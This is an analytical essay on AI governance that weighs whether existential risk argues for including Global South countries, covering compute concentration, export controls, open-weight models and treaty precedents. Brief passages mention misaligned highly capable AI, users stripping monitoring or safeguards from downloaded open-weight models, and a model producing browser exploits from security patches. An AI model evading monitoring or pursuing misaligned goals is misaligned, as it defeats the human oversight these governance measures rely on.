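# Existential risk as a reason for wider participation in AI governance, and the objection that it distracts from present harms

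## The two claims and who decides about AI today

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, technical standards, company policies and informal agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the international part dates from 2019 or later, and little of it is binding. Since 2023, much of the debate about AI governance has been about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers and governments see this risk as a reason to give more countries and people a say in decisions about AI. Critics respond that talk of extinction is itself harmful because it draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm.

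### The inclusion argument and the distraction objection

According to the inclusion argument, participation in AI decisions should widen because excluding most of the world raises the risk of a global catastrophe. Software crosses borders more easily than rules do. A developer who dislikes one country's rules can move to another, and a government that did not help write an agreement has less reason to enforce it. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, an essay from just before the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, the governance researcher Sumaya Nur Adan gave the example of AI tools that help design biological weapons. If a single country fails to stop their publication, the precautions of all the others may offer little protection.

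This argument is about safety, but it is often made alongside one about fairness, and the two are easy to confuse. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made both in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It argued that equity demands more voices in decisions about a technology that affects everyone, and that rules must also span the globe to avert arms races and "races to the bottom" on safety. Someone could accept either argument without the other. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman considers the need for a global regime to be perhaps the strongest case for inclusion. He was the UN body's principal researcher, so his view is not fully independent of its report.

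Adan describes three reasons policymakers in rich countries have for limiting AI governance to a small group of countries. Small groups of similar countries agree faster. A few countries produce most of the advanced technology, so for now it may be enough if those few coordinate. And rules adopted by a small group can spread to other countries, as the European Union's data protection law did. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) found that most research on governing catastrophic AI risk rests on a similar assumption, that poorer countries can play only a marginal part. They argue that countries such as India and Singapore, and certain coalitions, could matter a good deal.

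The distraction objection holds that existential framing, which presents AI policy as chiefly a matter of humanity's survival, takes attention, money or regulation away from harms AI systems already cause: discrimination, surveillance, disinformation, fraud, job loss, and poor working conditions for the data labellers who prepare training material. Legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited money, so what they devote to a hypothetical disaster cannot also go to helping people rejected by biased hiring software. Whether attention works like a fixed budget is a factual question, and much of the objection depends on the answer.

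In March 2023, critics objected that an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems distracted from present harms. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the document that did most to set the terms of the dispute. This 22-word statement put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics dispute the priority it sets. The statement proposes no policy or forum and does not specify who should act.

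The disagreement is partly between two research communities. AI safety researchers work mainly on the misuse of capable systems and the loss of control over them, while AI ethics researchers work mainly on harms to people and groups. These labels are imprecise, and many people work on both.

### Why both claims can be true

The inclusion argument is about who decides, while the distraction objection is about which harms get attention, so resolving one concern can leave the other unresolved. If all 193 members of the United Nations met for a week and discussed only runaway superintelligence, nobody could complain of exclusion, but the meeting would do nothing for a job applicant rejected by hiring software. If seven rich countries wrote excellent rules on hiring software and a dangerous system then emerged in a country they had never consulted, present harms would have received attention,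 but the inclusion argument would still have been right.

The inclusion argument depends on the catastrophic risk being real, because otherwise exclusion could not make it worse, though the argument from fairness would still hold. The distraction objection can hold even if the risk is real. A person may believe that AI could kill everyone and still conclude that governments have neglected fraud and surveillance.

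In practice the questions are connected, because the people who take part in governance help to set its agenda. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that major initiatives offered little on access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and AI in armed conflict, and took this as a sign that the regions which care about those topics were under-represented. The inference is reasonable, though it rests on what the initiatives left out. Still, people can object to who dominates the discussion without objecting to its focus. *Global South voices can shape artificial intelligence agenda*, a Kenyan opinion article published in The Standard in the weeks before the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, objects that advanced economies have dominated the discussion but calls their emphasis on safety and frontier risks "understandable".

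### Terms that the argument depends on

Catastrophic risk, a broader category than existential risk, covers serious damage to human wellbeing on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic, but not existential if societies rebuilt afterwards. Extinction or a permanent worldwide tyranny would be both. The inclusion argument usually concerns catastrophic risk. So does the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning, reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that there is currently no scientific guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause a catastrophe, whether by acting on its own or through misuse.

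The Global South means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, such as Kenya. Some authors prefer "Global Majority", which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines by economic marginalisation and by the racialisation of communities as ethnic minorities. Both terms have unclear boundaries. Abungu and colleagues count Singapore, a rich city-state, among Global South countries, and China is often included under both terms although it builds some of the world's most capable AI. The Global South therefore overlaps with the group of countries shut out of AI but is not identical to it.

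Participation means a real part in decisions, and three quite different groups can have one.

- *States.* Governments can negotiate. In July 2026 delegations from 163 countries came to a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.
- *Experts.* Specialists from many regions can assess the evidence on which governments act. The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 such people, who serve in a personal capacity and speak for no government.
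- *Publics.* Ordinary people can deliberate or vote. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result.

One kind of participation does not guarantee the others. A government can take part in every international meeting on AI without consulting its citizens, and an expert from Nairobi on a UN panel does not commit Kenya to anything. Attending a meeting also gives less influence than taking part in decisions. The Geneva meeting was a platform for discussion, and it produced a summary by its two chairs.

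### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private firms make most of the important decisions about it. Chesterman lists these decisions as what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it.

The firms are few and concentrated in a few countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. For 2025, the list includes 50 models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Industry produced 87 of the year's 95 models, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Epoch AI picks the entries by hand, partly for historical interest or citations, so the list indicates who is active but is not a complete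 count of frontier models.

Computing power, or compute, is the better measure of who could build the next frontier system. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. China's share is probably the least certain of these numbers, because Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips could make up about a third of Chinese compute. Ownership is even more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

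The companies that use AI chips don't always own them, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers each used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip: OpenAI about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide (Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million). All five developers are American companies or part of one. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all leading AI chips.

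Outsiders also depend on these firms for information. Stanford HAI found that developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, which makes it harder for independent researchers to check safety claims. The most common form of release, used for 45 of the 95, was internet access to a model that stays on machines the developer controls. The main alternative is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot take back parameters it has published, and whoever holds a copy makes every later decision about safeguards.

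At least a few states still have some control over AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and Okolo and Raji describe how European Union rules spread to countries that had no part in writing them. But a seat in an international forum does not give a government a say in a company's decisions. Chesterman points to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. In it, states committed to keeping their technology laws in line with international human rights law, but they only "call on" companies to respect human rights. This is a problem for the inclusion argument, because if the decisions that matter happen inside firms, including more governments will reduce catastrophic risk only where governments can make the firms comply.

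### How many countries take part in making the rules

The most quoted figure on exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, in which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted which of the 193 member states had joined each of seven international initiatives from outside the UN system. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, while 118 countries were party to none. Of the other 68, 44 had joined only one or two.

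| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |
| All | 193 | 118 |

The sample consists of the 2019 AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and of the G20; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty; a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI; a 2023 statement by ministers of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies; and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Because the sample includes a G7 statement, which only G7 members could join, no more than seven countries could have taken part in all seven initiatives. The figure of 118 is more informative, because several of the other initiatives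 were in principle open to many more countries.

The UN body's count is still limited. It covered endorsements, mostly of non-binding texts, and left out regional efforts such as the African Union's. It also left out a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, the initiatives it considered closest to global. A country among the 118 can still have a national AI strategy, and a country can sign the Bletchley declaration without gaining any influence over OpenAI.

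The count is also old. The UN body expected its analysis to go out of date "within months", and the General Assembly has since set up the scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue, which the United Nations (2026) describes as a platform for all governments. The 163 delegations in Geneva are not evidence of progress over the 75 countries that had joined at least one of the seven initiatives, because sending a delegation to a discussion is different from endorsing a text.

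### Chronology, May 2023 to autumn 2026

- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- **26 October 2023:** The UN Secretary-General convenes the advisory body, whose 39 members come from 33 countries.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **May 2024:** South Korea and Britain hold the second summit in Seoul.
- **September 2024:** The advisory body publishes its count, and UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact.
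- **February 2025:** France hosts the next summit in Paris, with "Action" in place of "Safety" in its name.
- **August 2025:** The General Assembly creates the scientific panel and the global dialogue, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records.
- **16–20 February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- **3 March 2026:** The UN panel meets for the first time, by the date in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.
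- **1 July 2026:** The panel releases its preliminary report.
- **6–7 July 2026:** Governments hold the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva.
- **27 October 2026:** Epoch AI publishes its estimates of where the world's AI chips have gone.

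## How countries left outside the rules could become the place where control fails

When a few governments agree on rules for AI, the rules bind only them, but the capabilities they worry about spread to other countries. Adan gives three reasons for the spread: AI development gets cheaper and easier, technical knowledge spreads, and important digital resources become free online. Many more countries will therefore probably gain capabilities that only a few have today. Rules that bind only the countries that wrote them will then not cover many of the places where something can go wrong.

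For some dangers, control has to fail in only one country. Adan gives the example of a country that fails to stop the publication of a biological design tool, a program that learns from data like protein sequences and proposes new molecules. Such a tool can help a drug developer, but it might also help someone who wants a weapon. These tools need comparatively little computing power, so she suspects that many countries may already have the resources to build harmful ones. Controls on advanced chips would do little to stop them. An attack would also take materials, a laboratory and skill, which each country can guard separately, but nobody can recall a published tool once thousands of people have copied it.

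This version of the inclusion argument covers only failures that spread across borders. Most harms from AI do not spread this way; biased hiring software in one country, for example, does not hurt applicants in another.

### The arithmetic of weak links

Abungu and colleagues open their paper with a warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". A simple model in which every country adds something to the risk is more useful than the literal reading, in which only the worst-governed country matters.

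Let pᵢ be the chance that country i has a disastrous failure in a given year, and assume that one failure anywhere is a disaster for everyone. Country i then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − pᵢ. If failures in different countries are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every country gets through, and the chance of at least one disaster is the remainder:

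1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Two invented cases show how much the total risk depends on the values of pᵢ. Suppose first that every country has the same risk, 0.5% a year. Ten countries together then face a 4.9% annual chance of disaster, and 100 countries face a 39% chance. If ten of the hundred adopted perfect rules and the other ninety did nothing, the total would fall only to 36%, so a small group of countries can't do much in this case.

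Suppose instead that two leading countries have a risk of 10% each and 100 others have a risk of 0.01% each. The two leaders together account for a risk of 19%, and the others for about 1%. Eliminating the risk in all 100 others would cut the total from 19.8% to 19%, whereas halving the risk in the two leaders would cut it to less than 11%.

Adan reports the reply that only a few leading countries need to coordinate for now, which depends on something like these last numbers. The reply is correct if each of the two leaders is a thousand times as risky as any other country. But the hundred other countries together would be as risky as the two leaders together if each had a yearly risk of about 0.2%, which is still only a fiftieth of a leader's. The disagreement is therefore about whether the yearly risk in an ordinary country is closer to one in 10,000 or one in 500, and nobody knows how to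 measure it.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Developers in many countries build on the same downloaded models, so one flaw, or one trick for misusing a model, can reach all of them in the same month. Failures with a shared cause tend to happen in the same year, so the chance of at least one failure in a given year is lower than the formula implies. If 100 countries each had an annual risk of 0.5% and always failed together, that chance would be 0.5%, not the 39% the formula gives. If no two countries ever failed in the same year, it would be 50%.

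The formula also treats each country's risk, pᵢ, as fixed, so it can't represent two important ways that one country's policy affects the risk in others. Strict rules in one country can drive a developer into another and raise the risk there. A leading country that lets a company publish a powerful model raises the risk everywhere at once.

### Supercomputers and rented data centres

Abungu and colleagues argue on technical grounds that the risk in some Global South countries is larger than it looks. They are concerned about AI that outperforms the best humans at demanding tasks, makes and carries out plans, and understands its strategic position. They think it plausible that such a system could cause a global catastrophe if its goals were wrong, and they ask where developers could find what they need to build one.

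According to the paper, some Global South countries are fairly likely to acquire supercomputers able to train highly capable AI, partly out of national ambition and partly because nobody is likely to bar a country like India from the best chips. By 2023 India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. The fastest, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world, and the chip company Nvidia had announced a partnership with the Indian conglomerate Reliance to build something more powerful.

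A government could respond by attaching conditions to the use of state-funded machines. Developers would have to report large training runs and pause them if the model showed both significant capabilities and misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with human values. Private operators would also have to report large runs, and might have to check who their customers are.

The expectation about chips has held up for India, which is not among the five countries the United States singled out for new licence requirements in November 2026. Brazil and Singapore, which the paper names alongside India as potentially influential, are on that list. Scale is a bigger difficulty, because the leading American developers each use hundreds of thousands of advanced chips or more, far more than a public machine that ranked 75th in 2023 has. State supercomputers are therefore unlikely to produce the first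 dangerous system, though they could produce a later one if training keeps getting cheaper.

Developers don't need to own a supercomputer, because they can rent one over the internet. Some of these machines are in colocation data centres, where several tenants lease capacity and the operator supplies power, cooling and connections. Abungu and colleagues cite an estimate that only 325 to 1,400 of the world's data centres were large enough (10 megawatts or more) to host an AI supercomputer in 2023. They argue that some of these were already in the Global South and that more would be built there because of cheap land, good fibre connections and governments eager for investment. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of capacity in India over ten years.

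The paper acknowledges the objection that American companies have tended to train their models close to home. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 in Iowa. But the paper argues that distance matters less for training because a training run, unlike a chatbot, doesn't have to exchange data with users constantly. Laws that keep data inside a country might also force companies to train there. The paper suggests that host governments could impose heavy penalties for failing to report large training runs, conduct random inspections, and cooperate closely with American or international regulators. It concedes that American regulation would remain the main check on American companies.

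Ten megawatts is now far too low a threshold. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so that much power would run at most about 14,000 of them, a small fraction of what any leading developer uses. But the paper's broader prediction, that data centres in these countries would matter to the control of advanced AI, has come true in South-East Asia. The prediction was mainly about American tenants, whereas Chinese tenants caused the alarm in Washington.

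### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau told exporters that chips for companies headquartered in China still needed a licence, even while it was not enforcing some other requirements (BIS, 2026). A Chinese company could get around such limits by renting chips, for example by training a model on chips that a data centre in Malaysia owned and kept on site.

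A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap by preventing circumvention through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone in the world who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

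"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts linked sites together, so operators can't avoid it by splitting the work among them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

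The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American-owned users are exempt if the exporter files reports. The official reason is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Data-centre investment in South-east Asia is good evidence that activity moves to where rules are looser. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that the region appealed to investors partly because it professed neutrality between Washington and Beijing. That neutrality has helped Malaysia attract nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, a figure reported in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

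The rule is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's text, which refers to undermining the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. That is a goal of national rivalry. A person could support it without worrying about runaway AI, or oppose it because a more intense race might make both sides careless.

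The rule is also relevant to the reply that only the leading states matter. Washington changed the terms for five countries without negotiating an agreement with them, and the bureau used a procedure that doesn't require public comment beforehand. Stan notes that governments which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and further licence rules. Singapore said it was talking to American authorities to review the details, and Malaysia said its data centres must comply. A state that controls the supply of chips can evidently get a good deal of compliance without giving other countries a say in the rules.

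Still, inspecting a data centre requires the help of the country it is in. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, funnelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The FBI asked for an inquiry, but Indonesian officials carried out the raid on the subsidiary's office in their country. They found unused server racks with the processors missing, which suggests the chips were never installed there. Malaysia's trade ministry began checking with customs whether chips that had entered the country had left again. Abungu and colleagues recommended such inspections and cooperation in 2023, though the governments acted under American pressure and had no part in writing the rule.

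### Human feedback as a bottleneck

Some of the labour behind AI models is in the Global South too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer has a base model answer many prompts, and workers choose the better answers. The developer trains a preference model to predict those choices, then trains the base model to give answers that the preference model scores highly. This makes chatbots more helpful and more likely to refuse harmful requests. Abungu and colleagues report that OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, to label data for limiting harmful outputs. They report that labellers in Kenya were paid about $13 to $16 a day.

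They propose that governments raise the minimum wage for this work, require psychological support for the workers, and tax the industry more heavily. Human feedback would then cost more, which would make highly capable AI harder to build. A poor country that adopted these measures would lose business, so they suggest that aid and loan conditions could encourage it to adopt them anyway.

Raising the price of human feedback is the paper's least convincing proposal for reducing catastrophic risk. Human feedback is one of the methods that make a model safer, so a higher price could lead a developer to build the same model with less of it. The paper assumes that companies would not want to release badly misaligned models, but a company can misjudge its own model. Companies can also move the work to another country. The paper concedes that rich companies might simply pay the higher price, and that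 feedback from AI systems might replace human feedback.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much developers still depend on these workers in 2026, because companies disclose little about whom they hire. Better pay and psychological support would help the workers in any case, and that is a stronger reason to provide both than the effect on highly capable AI.

### Fine-tuning open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data. This takes far less computing power than building a model from scratch. Abungu and colleagues describe low-rank adaptation, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. A refinement of this method cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single chip. Larger models need more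 memory, but still far less hardware than a frontier data centre contains.

In 2023 it was unclear how dangerous fine-tuned open models could be. Developers had fine-tuned small ones to imitate ChatGPT, and GPT-4 rated one of these, Vicuna, at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. More targeted tests then showed that such models had mostly copied ChatGPT's confident style without its knowledge. Another model, Orca, did better because its developers trained it on explanations as well as answers. The paper concludes that if developers release highly capable models openly, people elsewhere could turn them into models that are equally powerful and possibly misaligned. It names India and Singapore as places with the skills to do so. In a 2023 ranking of national AI capacity, Singapore came third overall and India came second for talent.

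The paper suggests that governments require developers who fine-tune the most advanced open models to assess the risks and report problems to an agency. Models that match the frontier would need built-in monitoring and a controlled release, and those with severe or very uncertain risks would need approval first. The paper acknowledges that this takes a capable agency, which many Global South countries lack, but argues that India and Singapore have shown through tax enforcement that they can run one. Monitoring is the weak part of the plan. It may work when a company offers a model as a service, but someone running a downloaded copy at home can remove it.

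By 2026 the imitation problem matters less, because open-weight models are themselves close to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both estimated the gap, as has *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | What the tests covered | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
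| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks deserve more weight than the public ones, since developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. That suggests the true lag is longer than the headline figures. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier advances suddenly. Some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has observed came in April 2026, with two closed models. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release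 but was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

Even so, a lag of several months is short compared with the years governments usually take to negotiate an agreement. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber capability for earlier open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that open models are also much cheaper to run, and that users can easily get round their safeguards because nobody controls access. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

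An experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026 shows how cheaply an attack could be developed. When developers of the Firefox browser repair a security flaw, the repair can appear in the public code before users receive the update. Researchers gave such repairs to GLM-5.3, a later version of the same Chinese model, and it identified the flaws from them. For six Firefox releases, it produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. Developing them requires neither a data centre nor a friendly government. A serious attack on a browser is far less severe than a global catastrophe, but the experiment makes it hard to believe that the risk in countries without frontier companies is close to zero.

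The premise about open models has therefore held up best of the paper's technical premises. But it gives wide participation less support than it seems to, because the weights come from developers in a few countries. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another strong open-weight model in the British tests, all come from companies in China, one of the two leading states. In the United States, the other leading state, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If both states stopped the release of dangerous weights, they would lower the risk in a hundred other countries without consulting any of them. The reply that only a few states matter is strong on this point, at least while so few countries can train such models.

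It is much weaker for biological design tools, which many countries may be able to build themselves, and it fails for model weights that are already public. Only the government of the country where someone misuses a downloaded copy can investigate, seize the machines or prosecute. Countries outside the agreements already have these powers. Whether they use them as the rule-makers want depends partly on how the rule-makers have treated those countries.

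## How exclusion is said to weaken international agreements

Supporters of the inclusion argument say that a state with no part in making AI safety rules has less reason to keep them, and may organise against them or join a rival group. For example, if a few powerful countries agreed on rules without Kenya and later asked it to seize a computer running a dangerous model, supporters would expect its government to be less willing to help.

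### Buy-in, lock-in and competing coalitions

Adan describes early inclusion as a form of diplomatic capital. She argues that governments are more likely to stay committed if they take part from the start and feel valued.

Adan's point about lock-in is that the founders of an agreement define the problem, and newcomers can usually accept or refuse the text but not rewrite it. Early AI agreements might, for example, focus on stopping dangerous technology from spreading. A government that hopes AI will make its country richer can see that as a plan to keep the technology away from it. Adan thinks such features could make wider support much harder to win later, even if the founders never intended that.

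She also warns that excluding countries gives other powers a chance to gain influence with them. When she wrote in 2023, China was already courting poorer countries through its Belt and Road infrastructure programme and had announced an AI study group within BRICS, a club of large emerging economies.

Abungu, Adan and colleagues expect "deep suspicion" from countries that have to fight for a voice. They also predict discontent inside rich countries, where many citizens, including immigrants from the excluded countries, would dislike the exclusion. They give no evidence for the second prediction.

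Buy-in and lock-in are easily confused, but they call for different remedies. If taking part in the talks itself creates commitment, a country should follow rules it helped write more readily than identical rules written by others. If the terms are what matter, an invitation without better terms will achieve little. A rival coalition adds to catastrophic risk only if its members take fewer precautions than they otherwise would have.

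### How poorer countries changed climate and patent rules

Abungu and colleagues think Global South countries could influence AI agreements because these countries have influenced other agreements. They acknowledge that this argument is mainly by analogy. Their main examples are about narratives, meaning stories about what a problem is, who caused it and what would solve it.

One narrative was that cutting carbon emissions would hold back economic growth in the countries that had done least to cause climate change. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, India's prime minister argued that developing countries needed room to grow and that rich countries should make the deepest cuts. The Paris Agreement says developed countries should take the lead with absolute emissions reductions across their whole economies, and only encourages developing countries to move in that direction. According to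 Abungu and colleagues, there is "no doubt" that pressure from India and its supporters made a big difference.

That claim is too confident. The principle that rich countries should do more had been in the UN climate convention since 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for rich countries. The Paris Agreement asked every country for a plan, which moved away from the position India was defending. India also had unusual leverage because it was the world's third-largest emitter, and an agreement without it would have been worth much less. Few countries have comparable leverage over AI.

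The TRIPS Agreement on patents is a better example. It came out of the 1986 to 1994 trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), and it required members to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. Developing countries were not formally excluded, and India and Brazil resisted strict patent rules in the talks for years. But the United States was threatening trade sanctions over patents at the time, and any country that wanted to join the WTO had to accept the whole package of agreements, including TRIPS.

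The AIDS epidemic then made the cost of patented drugs a matter of life and death. Abungu and colleagues describe how South Africa led developing countries in arguing that public health mattered more than patents. In 2001 the African Group and 17 other countries, including Brazil and India, asked for a special meeting on access to medicines. That November, all WTO members declared in Doha that governments could decide for themselves when to issue compulsory licences, which let another company make a patented drug without the owner's consent. In August 2003 they agreed that countries without adequate drug factories could import medicines made under such licences.

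The countries that complained about TRIPS had been present at the negotiations and objected to the terms, so exclusion in the ordinary sense did not cause the dispute. TRIPS is a good example of lock-in, because loosening rules that suited the richest members took a declaration, a waiver and finally an amendment that came into force in 2017. The practical gain was still smaller than the diplomatic one, since only Rwanda received medicine through the import scheme in its first two decades.

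It is also an awkward precedent for anyone who wants wider participation for the sake of safety, because developing countries used their seats to relax a rule. Relaxing a drug patent can save lives, but relaxing a limit on dangerous AI could cause deaths. Abungu and colleagues worry that poorer countries will come to see highly capable AI as crucial for their development, then support weaker international rules, relax their enforcement of privacy law and tolerate poor labour standards to attract AI companies. A report by the consultancy Access Partnership and the University of Pretoria had already urged African countries to focus on adopting AI, citing a projection that AI could double growth rates in countries like the United States and China by 2035. Abungu and colleagues suggest briefing decision-makers on the risks, for example at training conferences, but this seems a modest remedy next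 to the promise of doubled growth.

### Two treaties that collapsed

Adan cites two failures, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, as examples of the danger of early exclusion. She writes that both "seemingly faltered" because exclusion caused mistrust among the countries left out. The history of each agreement gives only limited support to that explanation.

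OECD members negotiated the investment agreement between 1995 and 1998. It would have protected foreign investors and let them bring claims against governments. Most developing countries had no part in the talks, though a few sent observers. The negotiators hoped other countries would join the finished treaty. Activists obtained a draft in 1997 and organised an international campaign against it. France withdrew in October 1998, and the talks ended that December.

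France, one of the countries negotiating the investment treaty, wanted to protect its film and other cultural industries. European governments were also in dispute with the United States over its sanctions on foreign companies that did business in Cuba. Secrecy and exclusion gave the campaigners a good argument, but the countries negotiating the treaty brought it down. Wider membership might not have saved it. When rich countries took investment rules to the WTO, many of its developing-country members opposed them, and the WTO dropped the subject in 2004.

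The anti-counterfeiting agreement was meant to strengthen the enforcement of copyrights, trademarks and other intellectual property. The United States, Japan, the European Union and eight other governments, including Mexico and Morocco, negotiated it from 2008 to 2010 without China, India or Brazil. China and India criticised the project at the WTO in 2010, but the European Parliament stopped it, rejecting it by 478 votes to 39 in July 2012 after large street protests over internet freedom and secret negotiations. The treaty needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it.

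Exclusion probably helped cause this failure, but the exclusion of European citizens mattered most. The protesters in Poland would have had much the same complaint if Indian and Brazilian diplomats had taken part in the same closed talks. For AI, this is a reason to involve legislatures and the public early. It is weaker evidence that leaving out governments makes a treaty collapse.

### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

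The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Chesterman calls it "arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history" and an example of how quickly governments can sometimes act. Its early years are a useful test of buy-in because two very large countries stayed out at first and later joined.

The UN Environment Programme organised the negotiations, which were open to countries at every income level, but industrialised countries dominated them because they made and used most of the chemicals. The text gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. India and China still refused to join, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and that poorer ones could not afford the substitutes.

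In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay the additional costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. The fund was probably the main reason India and China changed their minds, because it addressed their objection. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave them another reason to join.

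Having a seat did matter in one respect, because it gives developing countries a real say in how the fund spends its money. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee, and a decision that goes to a vote needs a majority of each group.

India's record on nuclear weapons suggests that including a country in negotiations achieves little if it finds the terms unacceptable. India belonged to the disarmament committee that negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. It refused to sign because the treaty allowed five states to keep their weapons, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Abungu and colleagues credit the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, with later making the treaty's reviews more balanced, but India still did not join.

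Taken together, the precedents support lock-in better than buy-in. Governments resisted terms that hurt them, whether or not they had attended the talks. Early participation can still help, because negotiators can find out which terms a country will refuse before the text becomes hard to change. But if an AI agreement invited 100 countries to hear about limits on their technology and offered them nothing in return, it would probably meet the same resistance that the Montreal Protocol first met from India and China.

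### The case for small groups

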